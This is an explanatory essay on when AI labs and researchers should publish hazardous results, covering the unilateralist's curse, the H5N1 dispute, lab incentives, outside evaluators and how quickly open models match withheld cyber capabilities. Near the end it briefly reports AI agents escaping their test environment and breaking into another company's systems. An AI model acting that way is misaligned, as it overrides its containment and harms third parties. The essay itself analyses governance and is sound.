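Each actor could also correct its own estimate. The winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize, so sensible bidders offer less than their own estimate. A lab could likewise estimate the value of publication on the assumption that it is the most optimistic lab. In one version of the model, where true values vary as much as the errors do, an actor should publish only if its estimate is at least 0.54 when there are two actors, or at least 1 when there are four, instead of using a threshold of zero.

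The remaining remedy is for each actor to keep its own opinion but let others decide. In principle, even an arbitrary rule would work, such as allowing only the tallest person to act. With ten labs, letting one arbitrary lab decide would reduce the chance of wrongful publication from 40 per cent to 5 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues prefer existing laws and customs, or a majority vote. Actors who cannot communicate could adopt a rule of acting only if they think a majority would approve. National laws are of limited use, however, because whichever government views a result most favourably can let its own labs publish it.

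It is also unclear who should vote. If only labs that have the method vote, the result may be skewed towards publication, because labs that thought this kind of work dangerous may never have started it. The people the method would harm also have a claim to be heard.

### Would rational labs avoid the curse?

The 40 per cent figure is based on the assumption that each lab acts on its own opinion. The forum post *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* uses a model of jury voting by Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer to argue that rational labs would not do so.

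A lab's choice affects the outcome only if all the others withhold, so a lab that thinks a result is safe should decide as if they had. If the others publish whenever they think a result is safe, their silence means that they all thought it dangerous. In a group of ten, one favourable opinion should not outweigh nine unfavourable ones, so the lab should withhold too. But if every lab reasons like this, they all withhold whatever they think, and a lab learns nothing from the others' silence. It then has only its own opinion to go on and should publish.

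The way out of this circle is an equilibrium in which labs that favour publication publish only some of the time. Suppose that useful and harmful results are equally common, that wrongful publication and wrongful silence are equally bad, and that each lab judges correctly with probability q. A lab with a favourable opinion publishes with probability σ, chosen so that it is indifferent between publishing and withholding:

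q(1 − qσ)ᴺ⁻¹ = (1 − q)[1 − (1 − q)σ]ᴺ⁻¹.

The left side is proportional to the chance that the result is useful and all the others withhold, and the right side to the chance that it is harmful and all the others withhold. σ is about 31 per cent for ten labs that are right 95 per cent of the time, and about 15 per cent for the post's example of 15 actors who are right 75 per cent of the time. The table compares this strategy with the alternatives.

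| How labs decide | 10 labs, 95% accurate: harmful result published | 10 labs: useful result withheld | 15 labs, 75% accurate: harmful result published | 15 labs: useful result withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own opinion | 40% | almost 0% | 99% | almost 0% |
| Each reasons strategically | 14% | 3% | 43% | 18% |
| One lab decides for all | 5% | 5% | 25% | 25% |
| Majority vote | almost 0% | almost 0% | 2% | 2% |

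Strategic reasoning thus weakens the curse considerably. Wrongful publication no longer becomes almost certain as the group grows, and with 75 per cent accuracy its chance levels off at about 42 per cent. But in both examples rational labs still make more mistakes overall than if one arbitrary lab decided for everyone, and far more than if they voted.

Real labs may not reason like this. Bostrom and colleagues doubted that people could do the calculation, and the best evidence comes from experiments on juries. When a conviction must be unanimous, a single vote to acquit frees the defendant, just as a single publication ends secrecy. A juror's vote therefore matters only if all the others vote to convict, and in theory a juror who leans towards acquittal should sometimes vote to convict anyway. Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, found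 that some individuals did this. But their juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of what the theory predicts. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, which used larger juries, found that people voted strategically, but less than the theory predicts.

Some of those jurors may have disliked casting the deciding vote. Esponda and Vespa (2012), in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction*, designed an experiment to test the reasoning alone. Each participant voted on the colour of a ball drawn from a jar, together with two computers that could see it, and won $2 if the majority was right. The computers always voted red if the ball was red, but sometimes voted red when it was blue. They could therefore disagree only when the ball was blue. The participant's vote decided the result only when the computers disagreed, so participants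 should always have voted blue. Without feedback, 79 per cent failed to work this out, and even with detailed feedback 50 per cent failed.

When other participants saw the computers' votes before casting their own, only 22 per cent failed. Those who succeeded then tried the original version, and 79 per cent of them failed. People could interpret a choice they had seen but had trouble drawing the same conclusion from one they had to imagine.

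Labs rarely know what a rival has found and withheld, so they usually have to guess. OpenAI had this problem with GPT-2. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), its account of the release, reports that OpenAI was largely unable to find out how far other groups had got in replicating the model, and recommends communication channels between labs. A confidential register of withheld results would go further, because a lab could see that others had made the same discovery and withheld it.

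### When one objection is enough

The same arithmetic applies to vetoes, which can suppress useful research. Suppose a paper needs approval from ten bodies, such as a university, a funder, a journal and several government agencies, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly thinking a useful result dangerous. If any one of them can block publication, the paper has a 40 per cent chance of being rejected. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse and compare it to the veto that each of five countries holds in the United Nations Security Council. Wrongly withholding a result does less lasting damage in one respect, since a lab can still publish it later, but the mistake is harder to notice because outsiders do not know what they are missing.

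Some critics think suppression is the greater danger. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, another forum post, lists people who did great good by defying those around them, such as Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman, and argues that a general principle of conformity would slow progress in every field. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record may favour people who defied their peers. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access presumably thought he should not. But they suggest that people may remember successful acts of defiance better than failed ones, and that past societies may have been so deferential that the curse pushed them in the right direction, whereas modern science rewards originality.

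The post also argues that well-meaning individuals are at most a minor problem where the danger is widely understood, as with weapons technology, but the hydrogen bomb is a counterexample. In the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how it worked, and each had kept it secret. Then staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

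Armstrong suggests special caution where no later safeguards exist, because the curse matters most there. In 2016 he gave future AI as an example. By contrast, a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch such problems.

### When publication helps defenders

Well-meaning labs can disagree about whether a result is dangerous to publish because publication helps both attackers and defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe weigh how much it helps attackers who could not have made the discovery themselves against how much it helps defenders. Defenders gain more if many people will work on a solution, if a good one exists and if it can reach everyone cheaply.

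Software flaws often meet the defenders' conditions. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers might well have found the flaw anyway. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system. Publishing nuclear weapons research gives defenders almost nothing, since a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build better shelters.

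Shevlane and Dafoe expected much of AI to be less like software, because its misuse often exploits social habits. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone, and no update can stop people from recognising each other by voice. Automatic detection may not solve the problem either. The team behind Grover, a model that writes fake news, found that articles that got past its detector were harder to detect afterwards. Defenders are also often large technology companies, which could make the same discoveries without a paper. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that a significant fraction of AI publications would make misuse worse, a larger fraction than in computer security. They did not weigh the other benefits of open science, which could still justify publishing.

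Later authors have disagreed about how far this argument applies. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) extends it to releasing whole AI models and agrees that this favours attackers more than releasing ordinary software does. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) objects that the earlier paper gave no evidence that open models had contributed to cyberattacks, and did not compare them with what attackers could already do using the internet or closed models. This criticism is fair, but it does not show that the risk was absent. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) finds useful parallels between AI and computer security, the comparison that Shevlane and Dafoe warned against. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats the balance between attackers and defenders as an open question, although it cites a study suggesting that attackers currently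 have the advantage in biosecurity.

Software security has become less reassuring as a benchmark. Stanley (2026), who handles reports of flaws in large software projects, describes his processes in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* as "bursting at the seams" under the current flood of reports. If maintainers cannot keep up, publishing a flaw helps defenders less. But if AI tools find flaws this easily, attackers can find them too, so keeping a flaw secret also achieves less.

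Researchers could shift the balance towards defenders by publishing defences along with their attacks, as Shevlane and Dafoe suggested. Few do so in research on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks, an area close to the attack method of labs A and B. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers in this area and found that 57 per cent acknowledged that the work could be misused, but only 15 per cent reported concrete countermeasures.

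Fields also differ in what they normally publish. Locksmiths called the researcher who published the master-key method irresponsible, but he came from computer security, where disclosure was normal. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) finds that security conferences favour papers on attacks, while AI conferences publish attacks and defences in nearly equal numbers. People trained in the same field may therefore misjudge a result in the same direction, in which case a vote among them would not correct the error.

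### The H5N1 dispute

In 2011, two teams found mutations that let H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use to study how flu might spread between people. H5N1 had killed about 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from person to person. Ron Fouchier, who led the Dutch team, called his version "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. He submitted his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin submitted his to *Nature*.

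The US government consulted its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). According to statements collected in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), the board unanimously advised in December that the papers report their general conclusions but omit the methods and other details needed to repeat the work. The advice was not binding, but the journals delayed publication. In January, the authors and other flu researchers also began a 60-day pause in experiments of this kind, later extended to a year.

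In February, a World Health Organization meeting of 22 people, including the researchers, preferred full publication. They thought the missing details would help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and that experts could guess them because the methods were not new. Later that month, Fouchier said that his virus was not highly lethal to ferrets that caught it through the air, according to CIDRAP News' *Details of H5N1 study spark queries from congressman, experts*.

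The board met again in March to consider revised manuscripts. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further revision. The majority thought that neither paper showed how to make a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. The minority thought that Fouchier's did, and that public health would benefit little in the near term.

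The dispute supports Bostrom and colleagues' claim that shared information need not produce agreement. All 18 voting members could read the same manuscripts and question the authors, yet they disagreed about what Fouchier's virus could do. The outcome then depended on the voting rule. If each member had held a veto, any one of the six who objected could have blocked his paper.

The reversal also shows a weakness in pooling judgments. In December the board's members had all relied on the same two manuscripts, without the data and clarifications that came later. A unanimous board would have been very unlikely to be wrong if its members' errors had been independent, but any mistake caused by the missing information would have been common to all of them. Adding more members with the same papers would not have corrected it.

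Some participants had a personal interest in the outcome, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, whose careers and credit were at stake. Michael Osterholm, one of the six who voted against Fouchier's paper, complained in a letter that the March meeting was one-sided and that the experts who advised it on how easily others could repeat the work did similar research themselves. *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (CIDRAP News, 2012) reported the letter, and *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (CIDRAP News, 2012) reported the denial by the National Institutes of Health, which had organised the meeting. Whether or not the complaint was justified, it resembles the worry about letting only those able to publish decide.

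The case is therefore not a pure example of the unilateralist's curse. Neither team published on its own judgement, although the board's advice could not have forced either to wait. The March votes may also be an imperfect measure of the members' views of the danger. Board member Ken Berns said in *One Study, Two Paths* that officials had found no good international way to pass the missing details to people who needed them, and that no agency was willing to do it. Some members may have voted to publish because the compromise they had recommended in December was no longer available.

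## What labs gain and lose by publishing

Labs A and B's private gain from publishing, v, largely determines which of the earlier games they are playing. The game is harmony if v is negative, and can be a stag hunt, a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock if v is positive, depending on its size. Companies don't announce their v, so the evidence for it comes from what they release, what they hold back and the reasons their staff give.

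### Leading labs with closed models

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper that the company wanted to protect its edge in AI, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* adds that papers the company considers strategic must wait six months before publication. One researcher could not imagine the company now releasing the Transformer paper, in which Google scientists introduced the design behind most of today's language models.

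An embargo makes sense if publishing hurts a lab only for a while. Suppose a paper would bring a lab 4 in credit at any time, but publishing it today would also help rivals catch up, a loss of 6 to the lab. The lab's net gain from publishing, v, is −2 now and 4 in six months, when its lead no longer matters. If the paper describes a hazardous method with a harm of 5, the lab starts in a harmony game. Six months later it is in a stag hunt, and it does better to withhold only if it is at least 80 per cent sure that its rivals will.

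Some of the papers would have embarrassed Google more than they helped its rivals. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that DeepMind held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. The second case is harder to classify, because a careful lab might also keep quiet about a flaw in another company's product until that company has fixed it. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind blocked some papers altogether. All four accounts rest on the same Financial Times interviews, so they count as one piece of evidence.

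Economists have found similar pressure on companies in general. In *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (2021), Arora, Belenzon and Sheer linked about 800,000 scientific papers by companies to the patents that cited them between 1980 and 2015. Companies published more papers when their own inventions drew on their research, and fewer when their rivals' inventions did. Fewer papers could mean that companies did less research or that they published less of it. Either way, a company seems to gain less from a paper that its competitors can use.

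*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), part of an annual series that is the broadest measure of what AI companies disclose, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, which range from the sources of training data to a model's effects on the economy. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41, close to the 37 of 2023. Part of the fall reflects stricter marking, as the team changed the indicators and set a higher standard for several of them, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). But companies also became less willing to take part, and only 30 per cent of those the team contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 per cent. In 2025 AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, stopped disclosing the computing power and energy it used for training.

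Few of these indicators concern hazardous results, but the gaps are still evidence about v, because much of the missing information would be useless to an attacker. For example, no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to measure its model. That figure would mainly help customers judge whether a high test score was deserved. Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, scored zero for basic information about the model, such as its size. Such broad secrecy suggests that the leading companies expect disclosure to hurt them whether or not the information is dangerous.

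Labs can withhold even safety information. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) says that Google promised at an international summit to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that describes how a developer built and tested a model. It published a simplified six-page card three weeks later. A summary of safety tests gives attackers little help, so fear of misuse probably does not explain the delay.

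However, customers can make disclosure profitable. IBM scored 95 out of 100, and the three highest scorers all sell mainly to other businesses. Companies of this kind earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing how they build their models. Business buyers may ask more questions before they trust a supplier with their data. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues add in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that publishing research helps labs attract investors and talented staff. A leading lab's v is therefore probably negative for a training method that rivals could copy, but may be positive for a striking demonstration of what its model can do.

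### Developers that release their weights

Companies that let anyone download their models evidently expect to gain by it. The best-known examples are now Chinese. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) describes several benefits. DeepSeek's open model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, which showed other Chinese start-ups how an open release could help them find investors and recruits. People who build on Alibaba's Qwen models may later buy its cloud services. Chinese companies also have too few advanced chips to train their next models and serve many users at the same time, so they give up less income by letting others run the current ones.

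DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave a similar account in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr. He thought secrecy would protect a lead only briefly, that the company lost little by publishing, and that engineers find it satisfying when others follow their work. If he is right that leads are short, a company that publishes gives away an advantage it would soon have lost anyway.

The Chinese state adds to these gains. In July 2026, Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness", and Webster suggests that widely used Chinese models may improve foreign opinion of China and put pressure on American companies' high prices. But Xi also called for security and control in the same speech. Webster thinks the government has not decided how to balance openness with control, and is sure that it could stop the releases. The government could therefore suddenly turn a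 Chinese developer's gain from openness into a loss. If the penalty were large enough, the developer would withhold its models regardless of what its foreign rivals did.

Adoption figures support the claim that openness attracts users. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) uses data from OpenRouter, a service that passes software developers' requests to many companies' models. In August 2026, eight of the ten models that processed the most text there had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly requests that month, after Google led for 51 weeks. In a survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79 per cent of developers used open models and 71 per cent used closed ones, although open models reached finished products less often.

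These figures measure v imperfectly. OpenRouter's data exclude people who use a company's own app, and Mozilla advocates open software. Popularity also differs from income, since other firms can host a downloaded model and keep what their customers pay. Still, DeepSeek more than doubled its prices for generated text in August 2026, so it presumably expects many customers to keep paying for access to a model whose weights they could download.

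Open-weight developers are also selective about what they publish. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for the training data. Wan and colleagues gave DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba an average of 30 out of 100, well below the average for all 13 companies. These developers release the weights, which attract users, and withhold what would help a competitor train an equally good model. This makes restraint harder, because the weights are both the most profitable part to publish and the easiest part for unskilled attackers to use.

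Their gain probably also depends on what others do. A developer with the only strong open model can attract everyone who wants one, but if a second developer releases one, the two have to share those users. The Next Web quotes Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, head of the Norwegian company Iris.ai, who urged Europe's smaller research communities to set themselves apart through collaboration as DeepMind became less open. If openness stands out more when the leaders don't publish, v1 is greater than v2, as in the original prisoner's dilemma. A leader that withholds research for commercial reasons may therefore increase the temptation for everyone else to publish.

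### Academic researchers

University researchers gain mainly credit from publishing, and they weigh that credit against possible harm, at least in principle. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. A strong majority thought machine-learning institutions should review work for potential harms before publication.

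This result is hard to reconcile with the view that most researchers are in a deadlock, where they would rather see everything published than accept a common limit. The result fits both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, because in either game a lab can want a rule that binds everyone and still publish when there is none. The survey cannot show which game is more common, since that depends on what researchers would do if they knew that others were holding back. Zhang and colleagues collected the answers in 2019, before chatbots made the field famous and far more lucrative.

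Authors can have their work reviewed without losing credit for it. Wasil and colleagues propose that labs store sensitive findings in private repositories that record the date, a modern version of the sealed envelope.

### When a publication reveals how far a lab has got

A lab that publishes also shows rivals how capable it is, which can change how hard they compete. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models this effect for two states racing to build a dangerous military technology, such as a powerful AI system.

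Each state has a research capability x, drawn at random from a range between 0 and some maximum. It chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety takes resources away from the race, so the state's performance is k = x − s. The chance that state 1 wins is

e^(mk₁) / [e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)].

The number m measures how decisive the race is. Luck matters a great deal when m is low, but when m is very high, even a slight advantage in performance almost guarantees victory. The winner then uses the technology, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for both states. A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − η if its rival wins safely, where η measures the enmity between them.

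Suppose the race is as decisive as possible and both states know each other's capabilities. The leader then wins, and in equilibrium its level of safety equals its lead in capability divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. The table shows the result for η = 0.9.

| Leader's advantage in capability | Leader's level of safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.45 | 0.5 | 50% |
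| 0.9 or more | 1 | 0% |

Rivals who learn that they are close in capability cut almost all their safety measures, while a leader who knows it is far ahead can be careful. The overall effect of openness depends on how often each case arises. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2, the model's formulas give an average risk of 38 per cent when both capabilities are public and 30 per cent when each state knows only its own. If neither state knows even its own capability, both choose full safety and there is no risk. But in less decisive races, where cutting safety adds little to the chance of winning, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer than private information.

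Cases from history illustrate the model. President Eisenhower gave little priority to the speed of the American satellite programme until the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957. An American satellite followed four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without provoking its rivals into a race. A false claim can also start a race. In the late 1950s, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the United States hurried to catch up. The Soviet arsenal barely existed, and by 1961 it held 4 long-range missiles to the United States' 40. The cases fit the model well, although its designers picked them as illustrations and did not test it against a full list of races.

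Players in this model can't choose whether to reveal their capabilities, so applying it to publishing takes a further step. Suppose the attack method is worth 3 to lab A in credit, with a harm of 5. If publishing it would alert a close rival, whose extra effort would lower A's payoff by a further 4, then A's v is −1 and it withholds in any case. If publishing would instead persuade a distant rival to give up, and that were worth 4 to A, its v would be 7 and it would publish whatever the rival did. On this reasoning, closely matched labs have the strongest private reasons for secrecy, and a lab far ahead has a reason to reveal its capabilities.

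The leading lab could discourage a rival with a convincing demonstration, without publishing the dangerous method behind it. The hazardous details would then add nothing to v, and Lab A would have less reason to release them than the figure of 7 suggests.

### What a lab's silence reveals

A lab that would lose by publishing keeps quiet whether or not it cares about the harm. Suppose an outsider knows that a lab has the attack method, and thinks the lab is equally likely to count a harm of 5 as its own loss or to ignore it. If the lab would lose 1 by publishing, it withholds in both cases, and the outsider learns nothing from its silence. If it would gain 3, a lab that ignored the harm would publish, so silence is good evidence that the lab counts the harm. Publishing is weaker evidence that a lab ignores the harm, because a lab that takes the harm seriously may still publish if it expects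 somebody else to publish first.

Companies often have both safety and commercial reasons to withhold research. In 2023, as Wasil and colleagues note, Anthropic said it rarely published research on AI capabilities because it did not want to speed up progress. The policy also kept its ideas from competitors. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it did not make all its safety-related information public because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive.

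A dispute over outside evaluators in autumn 2026 showed how far the two kinds of secret overlap. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be free to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon made a similar promise. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) then reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. Another person told Reuters that the information labs most want to protect can be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

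Both companies disputed part of this account. Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic said evaluators it already knew chose their own methods and decided what to publish, while it kept a right to review and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it removed confidential details but did not want to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

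Anthropic soon agreed to terms that help outsiders judge whether it has good reason to withhold information. In October it gave researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, roughly the same access as its own risk staff. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the conditions. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes and can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, which include customer data and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. The arrangement covers METR's own reports, but not research that Anthropic's scientists decide never to publish.

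The best evidence of restraint would be a lab withholding a result it could profit from publishing. An open-weight developer that withheld its strongest model because it was dangerous would lose users, recruits and attention, so the release rules of the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot are a better test of restraint than a closed lab's silence. A closed lab can show similar restraint by turning away some customers because of the harm a tool could do, and losing the revenue. A lab that only wants to stay ahead will hide its attack method but sell the resulting tool to anyone who pays.

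The lab might also give a rival the means to block the attack, which a company interested only in its lead would be slow to do. None of this would prove good intentions, since the lab may just fear lawsuits, which h also includes. But other labs mainly need to know whether it would stay silent when that meant giving up a large benefit.

A lab's motive for secrecy matters because commercial secrecy lasts only as long as it is profitable. A leader that falls behind may decide it has more to gain from attracting users than from keeping secrets. Mozilla notes that a major American lab returned to open weights in the summer of 2026. If rivals had mistaken such a lab's earlier secrecy for restraint, they would have trusted it too much.

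### Do safety slowdowns serve commercial ends?

The same doubt applies to recent calls to slow AI development. In 2026 Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk argued that the technology was moving too fast to be safe. *Is There a Secret Reason for the Industry-Wide AI Slowdown?* (Tangermann, 2026) reports several sceptical responses. The technology journalist Steven Vaughan-Nichols suggested that a slowdown could save OpenAI money on research, and that the big American companies may hope it will keep lesser rivals from catching up. The writer Cory Doctorow argued that the industry and the press may have exaggerated the danger of recent break-ins by AI agents.

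The companies do have these incentives, since a leader can keep its position and spend less if everyone slows down. But the critics offer no direct evidence that the companies spoke for this reason. The incidents were also real, even if Doctorow is right that people overstated them. OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over the danger, evidently believed it was real, although he also thought that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was behaving responsibly.

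A company's wish for its rivals to slow down too doesn't show whether it sincerely fears the technology or merely wants to save money. With either motive, it would lose ground if it cut its research budget alone, so it would ask its rivals to do the same.

The terms a company accepts would be better evidence of its motives. A company that wants to protect its lead will favour rules that keep everyone in their current positions, and will resist any that set it back more than its rivals. If a company agreed to slow down first, or to let competitors close part of the gap, commercial advantage would be a much weaker explanation for its behaviour.

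## How soon withheld capabilities appear in the open

Under the weakest-link rule, a lab that withholds a hazardous result can keep it from the public only until a more open lab produces the same result and releases it. Researchers can test this by measuring the delay between the first lab's result and the second lab's release. If the delay is several years, one lab's caution gives everyone else time to prepare, but if it is a few weeks, the lab has given up its private gain for almost no benefit.

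### GPT-2 and its replications

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage of English in plausible prose. It had trained four versions and released only the smallest, with 124 million parameters. It held back the other three, the largest with 1.5 billion, along with the training data and code. It worried that people would use the model to write fake news, fake reviews and spam, or to impersonate others online. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and promised to discuss it again in six months. It released the larger versions in May, August and November, and used the intervals to look for misuse.

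Meanwhile, outsiders were building their own copies of GPT-2. In June, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had trained a full-size version and would release it. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI staff and others, and his copy proved weaker than the original. On 20 August, OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet released a full-size version. Two days later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, recent graduates of Brown University, released theirs. They had used about $50,000 of cloud computing, and argued that because many others could do the same, releasing the model would help people study defences.

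OpenAI had withheld the full-size GPT-2 model for 189 days when another group released a copy it had built. OpenAI released the original 75 days later. Several groups had kept their own copies private, but one release was enough to make a comparable model public.

In November, OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Readers found the largest model's text only slightly more credible than the next largest model's, and OpenAI's detector caught about 95 per cent of it. GPT-2 is thus a poor test of how much harm restraint can prevent. It is also an imperfect test of independent discovery, because other developers already knew from the paper what to build and that it would work.

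### How far open models trail closed ones

More recent estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, which companies run on their own computers. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a general index of AI ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each open model, it counts the days from when the public could first use a closed model with at least the same score to when the open model's weights were released. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days.

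The 64 days are the better measure of how long restraint lasts, because the capability was already in the open during the other 29. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, came out 175 days behind. Under the weakest-link rule, Amazon's longer delay adds no protection, because Kimi's stronger weights were already public.

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models were roughly six to seven months behind the leading closed models on cybersecurity (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the best open model on Epoch's cybersecurity index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with a score of 160. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March, and in April GPT-5.5 scored 162 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 165. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores rest on only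 a few tests.

Part of the difference between three months and six or seven comes from when the delay was measured. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for about seven weeks when Epoch AI made its estimate, so its delay at release was closer to five months. Epoch's estimate also predates the release of Kimi's weights. The rest of the difference may reflect the subject area, since Epoch found an average delay of only four months on its general index in the first part of 2026.

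The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the delay for cybersecurity. Its report *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. The corresponding delay in 2025 was six to ten months. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that in 2024 Epoch AI put the general delay at five to 22 months, depending on the task. The methods differ, but the delay seems to have shrunk.

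The measured lag can depend more on the choice of test than on the date. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, 71 days behind OpenAI's GPT-4o. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, averaged four benchmarks and found that the same model had only just caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI launched in March 2023. Kimi K3.1 Pro also looks stronger on another index from Artificial Analysis. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that it scored 55 there in October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, the model Raschka's index pairs it with.

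Developers can also train their models to do well on benchmarks they have seen. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks, but eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. Estimates from public benchmarks may therefore understate the delay.

These estimates also leave out the time a lab has a capability before disclosing it. Raschka counts from the day the public could use a closed model. Epoch includes Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced but not released to the public, but it can count only models it knows about. The leading labs have stronger models than those they have released. If a lab has a capability for three months before announcing it, and an open model matches it two months after the announcement, the lab kept the capability from the public for five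 months, but the estimates record only two.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview is the closest recent parallel to GPT-2. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release (Chmura 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). The company instead gave access to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. AISI said the model represented one of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen, and that it could not predict from its own figures whether open models would match it.

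One open model came close to matching withheld hacking capabilities within five months. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened security controls. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then released the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify the model. GLM-5.3 was a large jump from its predecessor, GLM-5.2, which CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, had judged significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models.

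In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that the head start was over. They found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build a complete working attack on its own. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in portraying a free rival as reckless, but Epoch also gave the two models similar scores, 160 and 165.

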